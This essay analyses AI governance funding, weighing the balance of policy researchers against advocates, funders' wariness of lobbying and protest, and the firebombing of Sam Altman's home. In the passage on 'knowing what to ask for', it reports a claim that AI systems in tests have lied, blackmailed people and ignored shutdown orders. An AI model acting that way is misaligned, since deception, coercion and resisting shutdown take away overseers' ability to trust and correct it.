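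He used the websites of organisations he knew from three years in the field, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted people mainly by job title. A "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, and a "government relations associate" or "communications director" as an advocate. He split managers and support staff according to what their organisation did, and counted people as half-time if they seemed to work partly on other subjects. He found 202.5 full-time equivalent (FTE) researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He is confident that the true ratio under his method is between 3 and 4.

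He left out several groups that matter to the result. Because his argument concerns governance, he excluded technical safety researchers and people who recruit, raise funds or organise conferences. He also excluded most professors, anyone who thinks AI companies should be left entirely to themselves, and government employees, who are not supposed to campaign for particular policies. He left out his own ten staff because he expected them all to lose their jobs soon, and the 22 people at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI capabilities, because he could not tell whether they worked mainly on governance.

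The effect of the main choices is easy to calculate.

| Change to the count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add the Center's ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Add both | 224.5 | 65.75 | 3.4 |
| Add 64 researchers at three British groups | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
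| Assume researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half the effect | 182.25 | 65.9 | 2.8 |

The British row uses Green-Lowe's figures for GovAI, Apollo Research and the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose work he thinks American researchers could often use. He knows of no British group of similar size that lobbies the American government. The last row is his own allowance for researchers who also brief officials. He thinks they are usually worse at it than professionals, who can practise the same pitch in hundreds of offices and learn from people's faces what works. At that half rate, the two sides would be equal only if researchers spent nearly half of their working time on advocacy, which seems unlikely.

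So no single choice overturns the result. The sorting is harder to trust, because Green-Lowe made what he calls snap judgements about who works on AI governance and has not published the list. Some organisations on it prefer to look like ordinary Washington think tanks, and others fear attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. He thinks they are wrong to hide, because politicians who mistake a group for a general think tank have no reason to call it in an AI emergency, and those who discover its real focus have no reason to trust it. But he didn't want a dispute about privacy to distract from his argument, so he shares the list only with people who write to him with a specific question and whom he trusts not to pass it on. He says anyone could rebuild it from public sources in a few hours. The former member of staff thinks the real ratio is nearer five to one, but gives no separate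 count.

Job titles are a rough guide to who is a researcher and who is an advocate. The Center had a policy team of three and published 14 research papers, so some of its ten staff would have counted as researchers under Green-Lowe's own rules. Adding all ten therefore has a smaller effect than the table suggests.

### Carpenters and surveyors

Green-Lowe thinks AI governance should have more advocates than researchers, the reverse of the current balance. He argues that AI policy research does good mostly by making advocates more effective, so it is worth more when there are more advocates to help.

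He illustrates this with a building site. Suppose 1,000 workers have a year to build as many houses as they can on 300 acres. One of them should work full-time as a surveyor, because a good layout makes everyone else's work more productive. With only two workers, a full-time surveyor would be absurd, because they will be lucky to finish a couple of houses and won't run out of land. If a site has one carpenter and five surveyors, he would retrain one of the surveyors as a carpenter, even if it took six months.

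He extends the idea to chains of help, in which level 0 is passing a law that changes AI companies' incentives. Lobbying for the law is level 1, drafting it is level 2, commenting on a draft is level 3, and general theory is level 4. Each level helps only if the people at the level below use the work. He puts a 73-page RAND paper on whether AI could cause human extinction at level 4, because it mostly recommends more research and contains no request to any particular official. He compares writing such a paper to learning HTML to train for a marathon, which might help a runner choose a better browser, read reviews faster and buy better shoes. He would give perhaps 10 or 20 per cent of the field to drafting and similar support, and most of the rest to advocacy.

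The levels are a useful test of a particular paper, but they don't show how much value is lost at each step. A single paper can reach many people at once, and some of the most useful science is many steps from any patient or customer. When one reader agreed with the general point but not with the levels, Green-Lowe replied that he did not insist on any particular number of them. His firmer claim was that the 200th study of AI risk can't have much influence if there are only 60 advocates to use it.

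### What the right ratio would depend on

Elsewhere in the series, Green-Lowe proposes that the expected value of the field's work is something like the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy, so excellent ideas with no advocates achieve nothing. A slightly more general version of this formula shows what he would need to prove.

Suppose that output is A^a × R^r, where A is the number of advocates, R is the number of researchers, and the exponents a and r measure how strongly output responds to each. An exponent of 0.5 means that doubling the number of people in that job raises output by about 41 per cent. One more advocate raises output by a fraction of about a/A, and one more researcher by about r/R. If a/A is larger, moving people from research to advocacy raises output until the two fractions are equal. For a given total staff, output is therefore highest when A/R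 = a/r.

The split Green-Lowe found, 202.5 researchers to 55.75 advocates, is therefore right only if research's exponent is about 3.6 times advocacy's. If the exponents are equal, the 258 or so people in his count should be divided evenly, and at present one more advocate would add about 3.6 times as much output as one more researcher. An even split would raise output by 48 per cent if both exponents are 1, which matches his own formula if quality and power each grow in proportion to staff, and by 22 per cent if both are 0.5.

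This helps Green-Lowe's case, since it is not obvious why research should matter 3.6 times as much as advocacy. But his multiplier argument isn't enough to justify a majority of advocates. In the formula, researchers are worth more when there are more advocates, as he says, but the reverse is also true. A builder hires few surveyors because one survey serves the whole site and a second adds almost nothing, which in the formula means that surveyors have a tiny exponent. Green-Lowe needs to show that the same is true of policy research. If advocacy's exponent were four times research's, the best split would be about 207 advocates to 52 researchers, which is close to the reverse of the present numbers.

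The fifth post of *An Activist View of AI Governance* lists eleven "orphaned" policies that, by Green-Lowe's account, researchers proposed, often years ago, and nobody has since drafted in detail or taken to Congress. This is his best evidence that the field has too many researchers and too few advocates, because more ideas will not help much if existing ones are going unused. The offices that had never heard of the basic problem also support his case, since explaining a data centre takes no new research. However, part of what is missing is detailed drafting, which researchers could do without becoming lobbyists. Green-Lowe accepts this and asks those who won't become advocates to write bills instead of theory, and to spend 5 per cent of the time a paper took them on getting it to someone with power.

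The Center's staffing doesn't fit the building-site analogy well. Its main activity was meeting congressional staff, and two people did most of this. When Green-Lowe explained why he couldn't cut costs, he said those two needed the support of a public policy expert, a technical policy expert, two organisers, a communications director, a manager and operational staff. He would reasonably count the organisers and the communications director as advocates. That still leaves two policy experts for two lobbyists, and he thought the Center would lose credibility in Congress if it cut the team.

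### Objections to the model

The formula treats research and advocacy as parallel work, but research may have to come first. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, wrote that there was no consensus on how to respond to advanced AI, or even on whether speeding it up was good or bad. By 2023 he tentatively favoured some policies. Green-Lowe agrees that the field was right to concentrate on research a decade ago, but thinks the time for tentative views has passed. He argues that almost any sensible rule would be better than none. He values a life at $1 million and supposes that regulation gives a 0.1 per cent chance of avoiding a billion deaths. That makes regulation worth $1 trillion, against compliance costs of about $1 billion a year.

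The arithmetic is right, but the 0.1 per cent is an assumption that a cautious funder would want research to establish. Green-Lowe also argues that refining proposals is a poor use of time, because a strong coalition can pass a mediocre bill in a month when the news is full of AI, while an excellent bill with weak backing will fail. That may be true of passing laws, but he chose Congress because its laws last, and a law's quality matters a great deal when it is hard to repeal.

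Research may also do good without passing through advocates. A company can adopt a new testing method because its own engineers find it useful. An agency official can read a paper and write to its author, and a researcher can leave a think tank for a government job. Green-Lowe puts the people who write industry standards at level 0 if companies feel bound to follow those standards, so research that such people use directly is only one step away. He places a paper on who should design tests of AI systems at level 4 because it recommends nothing to any politician, but a company or a standards body might have a use for it that he doesn't consider. He would reply that companies under competitive pressure will drop any voluntary measure that costs them much. He cites OpenAI's promise to give 20 per cent of its computing power to safety research, which he says it broke without financial penalty.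 If he is right, research that companies adopt freely helps mostly with measures that cost them little.

The calculation also assumes that people can move between the two jobs, and Green-Lowe's views on this are hard to reconcile. He discounts the lobbying that researchers do on the side because he thinks the best advocates are usually extroverts who like meeting strangers and can read their feelings, and that these traits are uncommon among people who chose a life of reading and writing. But he also wants as many researchers as possible to become advocates. Both views could be right if enough researchers are already in the wrong job, or if training helps a lot, as it does for his surveyor. Some readers encouraged him, including one who thought that too many effective altruists want to work remotely behind a computer and keep away from the places where things change.

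Training for advocates is scarce, however. The former Center staff member counted more than ten fellowships that prepare people for AI safety research and none that leads directly into advocacy, and says that most advocates have at least ten years' experience. The Center had trouble finding suitable people even when money was plentiful. If trained advocates are the bottleneck, funders could double their spending on advocacy and see few new advocates for several years. That would be a reason to pay for training soon. The shortage of training also means that the ratio alone can't show that funders have turned down good people.

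### Do grant-makers know enough about politics?

Green-Lowe attributes the imbalance to researchers handing out the money. He reviewed the public biographies of people who appeared to work on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had backed the Center more than once. He counted people as political experts only if they had worked full-time in politics or government for several years, including at least one job persuading others to adopt a position. Think tank work did not count.

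He found one clear political expert, five borderline cases and ten people with minor experience, such as a few internships. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each person with minor experience as 15 per cent of one, for a total of five. On the research side he counted 15 people, and partial credit for others brought the total to 19, so researchers outnumbered political experts by almost four to one. His weights are arbitrary, and the borderline cases included jobs at Longview that nobody had yet filled. But even if all five borderline cases counted as full experts, there would still be 16.5 researchers to 7.5 experts.

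He thinks this ratio is close to the one he found in the field because people tend to understand and trust others with the same background. That is plausible, but the similarity is weak evidence for it. He counted staff rather than grants, and his list may include many people whom none of the five funders pays. If a movement attracts bookish people, both its think tanks and its grant-making teams will have many researchers, even if neither causes the other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund fits his theory better, since he rates it above the others for political experience and it was the one that had funded the Center.

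Green-Lowe concedes that funders had begun to recruit policy experts. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after it decided not to fund the Center, and in June Longview advertised for an AI policy expert. He considers this too little, too late, given that AI regulation had been front-page news throughout 2023. He wants Open Philanthropy to add at least two advocacy experts and most of the other funders to add at least one each. When he sent the five funders a draft, several corrected factual errors, but none gave him an explanation he found satisfactory. One grant manager told him that public complaints like his would make it harder to recruit the people he wanted them to hire.

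The sharpest reply came from the head of Lightcone, a non-profit that runs the conference venue Lighthaven, who pointed out that Open Philanthropy's relevant teams had only about ten people, and that it had helped to found a Washington think tank and regularly talked with people who had policy experience. Lightcone had likewise renovated a large property without an architect on its core staff, hiring one when needed. Green-Lowe answered that most people at such think tanks are researchers too, and that a funder needs advice from people who have run campaigns or served in government. He had already written that some of the advisers whom funders consult are young and new to Washington, and that a grant-maker can ignore a consultant more easily than a colleague. Another commenter agreed with him on the last point, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic employ former federal officials on their own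 policy teams.

In a separate discussion, an Open Philanthropy employee wrote that the organisation was quite keen on supporting advocacy and public communication but had taken a while to get enough staff who could learn about the opportunities and begin to fund them. The employee conceded more to Green-Lowe than Lightcone did in its reply, agreeing that the funder had lacked people who could judge advocacy proposals but disagreeing that it had looked down on such proposals in the meantime.

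Besides changes in hiring, Green-Lowe wants funders to judge proposals more formally, as he argues in the last post of *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties, where applicants knew in advance how many points they could earn for each result, such as the share of clients who got health insurance. He could not learn from AI funders how many meetings or changes to bills they expected for $2 million. He would let grant-makers overrule a proposal's score if they wrote down why.

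Publishing what they expect would take funders little effort and would help applicants. I am less sure that scoring would help lobbyists, because the former member of the Center's staff makes almost the opposite complaint, that funders already favour groups with quick and concrete results. The Center planned to build relationships and have a bill ready for when a disaster made Congress want one. Funders could award points for 406 meetings, but they would have trouble telling from the score whether staffers would call the group in a crisis or had met with it only out of politeness.

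## The case that low support reflects judgement, not disrespect

None of the funders gave Green-Lowe an explanation that satisfied him, but people at Open Philanthropy have publicly explained why they are wary of advocacy. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its AI governance grants, has said the most. He thinks a bad campaign can do damage that a bad paper usually can't, and that people should know which laws would help before they push for them. He doesn't argue that lobbying is lesser work than research.

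### When failure does harm

In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which Green-Lowe criticised as out of date, Muehlhauser wrote that for many policy goals he did not know whether success would be good or bad. Tighter rules in America and Europe might reduce the danger from AI, or they might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. He called this problem "sign uncertainty", because it is unclear whether the effect would be positive or negative.

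He illustrated it with two imaginary grants of $1 million. Each has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. The first does nothing if it fails, while the second also has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm. The last two rows of the table use his method to test the two main replies.

| Grant of $1 million | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net value | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
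| Failure does nothing | 40 | 0 | 40 | $25,000 |
| Failure may do harm | 40 | 20 | 20 | $50,000 |
| Same risk, but success is worth 150 units | 60 | 20 | 40 | $25,000 |
| Same risk, but half the harm would happen anyway | 40 | 10 | 30 | $33,333 |

Muehlhauser did not label the first grant as research and the second as advocacy, but he did write that he had encountered sign uncertainty (not knowing whether a grant's net effect would be good or bad) more often in AI governance than in some other areas, such as technical alignment grants.

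One reply is that a law can achieve far more than a paper, so some risk is worth taking in advocacy. In this example, success would have to be worth 50% more to make up for the possible harm. Green-Lowe thinks the real difference is much larger. The other reply, from the former Center for AI Policy staff member, is that AI is entering politics whether or not safety advocates take part, so advocates should answer only for the harm they add. The same writer accepts that the risk justifies a higher bar for advocacy. That seems fair given the arithmetic, but we would need better numbers to work out how much higher the bar should be.

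A successful campaign can also do harm. Congress has historically repealed fewer than one law per two-year term, according to the former staff member, so a clumsy AI law could last for decades. The writer suggests a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless Congress renews it. That would limit the damage from a bad law but give up some of the permanence that led Green-Lowe to choose Congress.

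In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, the fourth post in his series, Green-Lowe responds to fears about regulation's side effects. He doubts that companies would move abroad, and cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who dismissed such threats as "theater". He also doubts that regulation would leave the market to a few giants, since a company that can spend $1 billion on computing can spend $1 million on an audit. The Center's bill identified the most advanced systems partly by the computing power used to train them. That measure could become obsolete, so the bill created an office to update the thresholds. He argues that even an outdated law would have protected people in the meantime.

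One reader answered that investment could drift to other countries even if the companies stayed, and that American cloud firms might end up offering Chinese models. Green-Lowe was willing to give up a little American influence to lower the risk of catastrophe. His answers work fairly well for mandatory audits, which cost little. They are weaker for a pause on building more powerful AI, which would cost the industry far more and could do more harm if it were a mistake. Uncertainty about whether advocacy does more good than harm therefore counts more heavily against PauseAI US than against the Center.

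### Has advocacy made AI partisan?

The example of backfire that people cite most readily in this debate involves technical proposals, not protests. A commenter on Green-Lowe's post argued that AI safety advocates had taken such proposals to the Biden administration, which adopted some of them, and that this alone had turned Republicans against something they had been neutral about. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report safety test results, and President Trump later repealed it.

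Green-Lowe agreed that going around Congress had been careless. An executive order has no co-sponsors from the other party, and he thought this one would have reduced the danger only slightly, because a company could report that its system seemed risky and release it anyway. The commenter still saw some value in the order, since a company that has to report bad results has a reason to avoid them. The two also disagreed about how long the damage would last. Green-Lowe said the Republican staffers he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to learn the new administration's position.

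These are a few people's impressions, and Republicans might have opposed any AI policy that Biden supported. But if the commenter is right, the example weakens the argument for preferring quiet work because it polarises less, since officials and experts brought about the order through the kind of access that insiders value.

Green-Lowe thinks advocates can avoid partisanship with about four hours of training per person. They can learn to stop comparing AI with climate change or COVID-19, endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, and hire staff from whichever party their office lacks. He admits that a sufficiently rude lobbyist can do more harm than good, but thinks ordinary politeness prevents this. The advice is sensible, but it covers only what advocates control, and one party can adopt a group's issue while the other rejects it, however well the group behaves.

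The funders' record on partisanship is mixed. Muehlhauser, who posts on the EA Forum as lukeprog, wrote around the end of 2024 that most people in AI policy were personally left of centre, and that engaging conservatives was especially urgent and neglected. Asked whether Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, would pay for such work, he conceded that it had declined some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. A critic replied that this gave new groups a strong reason to avoid working with the political right. Muehlhauser answered that other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, and that after years of searching his team had found few proposals good enough to recommend. He added that Good Ventures did fund people who worked with Republicans, including fellows placed in government. If funders are worried about polarisation, a main donor that avoids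 some conservative groups makes their task harder. But the refusal seems to come from that donor's political preferences, so it is weak evidence about whether the donor or his advisers respect lobbyists.

Campaigners may also choose the wrong moment. The policy writer Anton Leicht worries that a failed bill can strengthen its opponents, as with SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Leicht argued that if even California rejected a fairly modest bill, policymakers elsewhere might conclude that the case for such bills was weak. Green-Lowe replied that years of warnings without a bill would have made people doubt that the warnings were sincere. The veto did not prevent legislation in California, which enacted a narrower law, SB 53, the following year.

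### Knowing what to ask for

By 2023, Muehlhauser was less uncertain. In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, he listed a dozen goals that he thought would probably help. He wrote that America generally over-regulates and that most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation. But he thought "ambitious and thoughtful regulation is warranted" when half the experts on a technology see a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. He stressed that these were his own opinions and that he might easily change them.

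People who are much more alarmed may also support only a few specific policies. *Early US policy priorities for AGI* comes from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had said publicly that he struggled with courage at OpenAI. The group says it is entirely comfortable with only a few specific policies. It wants a congressional select committee on AGI, a registry of AI chips, and equipment that would let data centres run AI systems without training new ones. Timidity is unlikely to explain why this group's list is so short. But a short list is enough to start lobbying with, and a chip registry is similar to the Center's proposal that wholesalers report large sales of chips.

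Green-Lowe thinks such caution made sense in the early years of AI governance. He compares that period to the time of Gregor Mendel, when biologists still disagreed about what made species different and it would have been too soon to write laws protecting biodiversity. He says researchers now understand why AI systems can develop harmful goals, and that in tests systems have lied, blackmailed people and ignored orders to shut down. He concludes that the right amount of regulation can't be zero.

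A lobbyist can't tell from that conclusion which bill to support. Green-Lowe answers that developers should have to consult someone else, such as an auditor, insurer or regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar system. This requirement is modest enough that it seems unlikely to do great harm, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to it. A funder could still reasonably want more research before supporting a licensing system or a worldwide moratorium.

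Open Philanthropy's own example shows how research and persuasion can work together. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force that wrote a report on what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for the report's authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn recalled that they built a consensus among senators within three to four weeks. Ash Carter, one of the authors, stayed behind after a briefing to help draft the law, which by 2013 had helped dismantle more than 7,600 nuclear warheads.

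The story supports the funders, because the research was ready when the crisis came. It also supports Green-Lowe, because the report reached the senators only when someone took it to them, and its author then helped write the bill. But Carter was a Harvard expert whom the senators already had reason to trust, and few AI advocates are in that position.

### Blunt messages and bad arguments

Officials and the engineers who advise them may stop listening to people who exaggerate. In the discussion about why Open Philanthropy did not fund several advocacy groups, one of its employees, speaking personally, wrote that they were "very, very nervous about getting short-term victories by making bad arguments." The employee said that even Congress had complained about weak arguments for AI safety. Researchers in other fields have run experiments on whether scientists lose credibility when they campaign,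 but the employee didn't cite any.

The employee's judgements varied from group to group. The employee thought ControlAI, a British non-profit, should have called the companies' voluntary safety policies insufficient rather than counterproductive, because attacking them outright might discourage companies from adopting any. The employee praised the protest at Meta, where Elmore's group handed out copies of a research paper, and thought it could start useful conversations among the staff. The employee considered calling for a pause "complicated", since the public seemed to like the idea but the experts officials rely on might not. The employee also worried that activists sometimes simplify or overstate their claims.

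Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, wrote that people who think superintelligence would kill everyone should say so "loudly and repeatedly", and that lack of political will is the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He has believed since 2010 that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, although he is less sure once he takes other people's opinions into account. But he thinks public argument has limited effect while the evidence is unclear and AI has caused few deaths. Most of the concrete gains he lists, such as export controls on chips and the network of government AI safety institutes, came from dozens of people working for years mostly out of public view.

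Other Forum members have been much harsher about PauseAI. One called its methods a "cargo cult" of the climate movement. The critic argued that AI campaigners, unlike climate protesters, have no scientific consensus to point to, so blockading an AI company would only make them look like cranks. The same critic feared that PauseAI would seek allies among people who oppose AI for other reasons, such as copyright owners, and end up supporting rules that had little to do with extinction or that helped the largest companies.

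A second critic said that PauseAI's protesters called Dario Amodei and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, evil. Asked for evidence, he linked to a video in which protesters chanted that AI companies "suck" and that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were reckless. He admitted he might have misremembered, but said he was still broadly right and that the chants would look unserious to people who knew little about the subject. Another member found the chants tame by the standards of street protest.

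The protesters' word "reckless" is close to what the main funder's own staff say. Muehlhauser has written that the leading AI companies create enormous risks for humanity, that their precautions are inadequate and that people should criticise specific reckless behaviour more often. He and the protesters agree on much of the substance, but the critic objected to chanting the word outside an office. Experiments on other movements are a better guide than embarrassment to whether such chants help or hurt more moderate groups.

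The press release in which Elmore mixed up two OpenAI documents raises a more practical worry. Elmore explained that she had planned a general protest and added the Pentagon contract as its immediate demand when the story broke. Her proofreaders missed the error, and she decided that her first employee would check every public statement. Her critic thought she should have dropped the demand. A funder could hesitate without thinking she was dishonest, because a group with one overworked spokesperson will make mistakes in public. But the funder could also respond by paying for a second employee.

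One advocate's mistake may also make officials less willing to listen to others. A Forum member compared AI policy to a professional football match in which an amateur insists on joining the team, leaving the others to cover for the errors. Another replied that the professionals had no strikers and were not trying to score. The first writer said this was false but that confidentiality prevented any details, which another reader thought was part of the problem. Outsiders cannot check what quiet policy work has achieved, nor can they check which congressional offices accepted the Center's changes.

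Some funders have a similar worry about competent groups, that each advocacy organisation takes up time officials could have given to a better one. The former Center staff member doubts this, and points to Representative Bill Foster, who came to the Center's demonstration day and has since attended other AI safety events. One congressman is weak evidence, but a meeting that interests someone in a subject could plausibly lead to more meetings.

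### The case against a popular movement

Leicht's larger objection is to recruiting the public at all. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he warned that advocates were about to change the AI debate for the worse by trying to organise a constituency to put pressure on politicians. He thinks AI safety has two political strengths, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in the AI news publication Transformer. He also expects such a movement to stop campaigning on the danger of extinction, because other issues, such as opposing data centres or protecting children, draw bigger crowds. The laws that satisfy those crowds may do little about superintelligence.

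There is some evidence for this. A 2025 poll by Seismic found that extinction ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how little connects Hollywood writers who strike over AI, residents who oppose a data centre and researchers who write about the singularity. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He told Transformer that Congress will pass AI laws one way or another, and that the groups that organise will shape them. If extinction is the public's lowest concern, a campaign about extinction alone may have no say in those laws.

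McCoy makes a strong argument against staying out of public politics, but it doesn't remove Leicht's worry, because a coalition can win a law on jobs and surveillance that gives its smallest partner nothing. Leicht's objection wouldn't justify refusing to fund professional lobbyists who ask for audits, though, since they don't need a mass following.

Protests may also fail to grow. Elmore has argued that small protests are the only way to get to big ones. Critics cited the campaigns against an American internet piracy bill and a railway station in Stuttgart, which one participant said became large almost at once. Someone else pointed out that Stuttgart had a long tradition of environmental protest to build on. Elmore said that her San Francisco protests had stayed at 25 to 40 people, although she had added other cities. In March 2026 a separate campaign, Stop the AI Race, drew between a few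 dozen and a couple of hundred people to a march past AI company offices in San Francisco. The movement has grown a little, but a funder who expected the crowds to multiply has had good reason to be disappointed.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI, and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public Discord group over about two years.

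PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Within 48 hours police had also arrested two people over a shooting at the house, and released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection with the first suspect.

One critic of protest had warned of something like this in an earlier argument with Elmore, saying that people already associate protests with riots and anti-technology protests with the Unabomber, and that AI companies would encourage the association. Elmore replied that only people in her critics' own circle thought that way, and that the fear of backfire was baseless. The fear is harder to call baseless after the attack, because a newspaper can now connect the group's name with a firebomb.

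The 34 messages are poor evidence that PauseAI caused the attack. A public chat group about the dangers of AI will attract people who are frightened of AI, including some who might turn violent anyway, and 34 messages in two years is fewer than two a month. Researchers, authors and grant-makers have all written about the suspect's fear, that AI could cause extinction. If spreading that fear is dangerous, a bestselling book or a research institute's essay is as open to the objection as a protest, and Muehlhauser's advice to speak loudly is risky too. Organisers can still be at fault for language that seems to invite violence. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down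 the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the companies down.

The attack has strengthened both sides' opinions. Transformer argued that it might have happened because a community raised the alarm before building an organisation where frightened people could do something useful. The article noted that decades of climate activism had not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. That is somewhat reassuring, but climate campaigners rarely say that a handful of named executives may kill everyone within a few years. Many people outside the field celebrated the attack online, while those inside condemned it. So the anger does not come only from AI safety groups, and a group that recruits from the general public will have to manage it.

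### What counts as a result

Funders also struggle to tell whether advocacy works. Green-Lowe said that at least one large donor tried to estimate how much good the Center's laws would do and how close they had come to passing. He did not see why this counted against the Center, whose laws were less likely to pass but would do more good. In principle he is right, since a 2 per cent chance of passing a law that does 100 units of good is worth as much as a 50 per cent chance of passing one that does 4. But in practice nobody can distinguish a 2 per cent chance from a 0.2 per cent chance, and the comparison depends on that difference.

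Even a good campaign can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with it. Green-Lowe recalls that Congress was seriously considering a Patients' Bill of Rights in the summer of 2001, until the attacks of 11 September pushed it aside. He argues that donors to that campaign were unlucky, and that extra money raises a campaign's chances even when it loses. That is likely, but funders can't learn from failure if any losing group can say it was unlucky. The former Center staff member wrote, with unusual frankness, that nobody really knows what the Center achieved.

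Public campaigns produce better numbers, but not necessarily better evidence of their effect. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on ControlAI's work in April, the group's own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total. One video that it paid an established creator to make drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode it sponsored on a popular science show drew 1.8 million. These figures are a strong reason to hire creators who already have an audience, but they don't show that any viewers went on to call a legislator.

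Policy research has the same problem, because its influence is hard to measure even though published papers are easy to count. Muehlhauser's own examples of quiet success include companies' voluntary safety policies, and he says only that such gains are arguably progress. This difficulty is a good reason to doubt claims on both sides. It favours research only if a funder accepts the paper itself as the result.

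### Saying no to one group

A funder can value a group's work and still decline to fund it. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy declines the great majority of proposals, often because another donor would suit the work better or because it has other priorities that quarter. He added that most of the public guesses he had seen about its reasons were wrong. Open Philanthropy had also said that it would set a higher bar for recommending grants that could take up much of Good Ventures' limited attention. A controversial campaign needs more of a donor's attention than a university laboratory does, so that higher bar could disadvantage campaigners even if everyone involved admired them.

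The refusal to fund the Center could have several explanations. The Open Philanthropy employee had written that it was doing good work and seemed to be learning quickly, but had less of a track record than other groups. Its co-founder Thomas Larsen then left in the spring of 2024, less than a year after starting it. By Green-Lowe's account, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, doubted that the Center was strong enough to succeed before superintelligence arrived, and preferred research and forecasting. One Forum reader guessed that funders had trusted Larsen personally and withdrew when he did. Green-Lowe came to agree, and thought they had given his departure far too much weight. If so, the funders misjudged one organisation rather than looked down on lobbyists.

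Open Philanthropy has also funded some advocacy. The employee said it had funded policy advocacy by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and by the analyst Sam Hammond because both communicated well with policymakers and understood the technical problems. The former Center staff member also found a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobbying group with its own policy researchers. The employee would have been excited to see people with long experience in Congress meet with staffers, and people who had run successful animal welfare campaigns apply the same techniques to AI.

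The objections about bad laws and partisanship apply to some degree to anyone who tries to change the law, including a researcher who drafts a bill. Inexperience, overstatement and offensive language are faults of particular groups, and funders could overcome some of them with training and staff. The objections to crowds and to an immediate pause apply mainly to PauseAI and its allies. A funder who accepted all of these arguments would still have good reason to pay for experienced lobbyists who ask for audits. The Center came fairly close to fitting that description, but it lacked the experience.

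Open Philanthropy still tends to prefer people who resemble researchers. The employee wrote that some of the most useful advocacy "looks a lot like research", because it explains an idea clearly enough for others to take it up. Muehlhauser said most of the money had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, and less to promoting specific policies, because so much about the risk was uncertain. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, offered money for research, training and mentorship, but also sought people with political and communication skills.

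*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (Coefficient Giving, July 2026) announced that Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, would lead the funder's American AI policy work and government relations. He said philanthropy should ensure there are "well-vetted ideas on the shelf and thoughtful people in the room". His earlier jobs were at think tanks and a university research centre, a background that Green-Lowe's count of political experts would leave out. But the Open Philanthropy employee had called the Institute's work advocacy, and by that standard the funder had put an advocate in charge.

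## What surveys say about how policy work is valued

One appointment is little evidence of how the rest of the movement sees people like Watney. Since 2017, organisers have repeatedly asked effective altruism's leaders which skills the movement lacks, and others have surveyed ordinary members and AI safety researchers. None of them asked respondents how much they respect lobbyists or protesters, so the results are only indirect evidence of their status.

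### What leaders said they needed

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017) reports the answers of 38 people, most of whom had attended a leaders' forum in Oakland that August. They worked at places such as Open Philanthropy, MIRI and 80,000 Hours, and said which skills their own organisation and the movement as a whole needed more of. The next round, *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), had 37 respondents, who could choose up to six skills for each question. Some of the results are below, as the number of people who chose each skill.

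| Skill | Own organisation, 2017 | Whole movement, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | Whole movement, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and policy experts | 6 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
| Machine learning and technical AI expertise | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| Generalist researchers | 20 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
| Operations | 10 | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Movement builders, public speakers and campaign leaders | 8 | 14 | 5 | 8 |
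| Philosophers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Government and policy experts came first among the movement's needs in both years, ahead of technical AI experts. This is evidence against the view that the leaders saw policy as a sideline. But hardly any of them wanted to hire a policy expert themselves, so a sceptic could read the 23 mentions as praise for work the leaders would rather leave to others.

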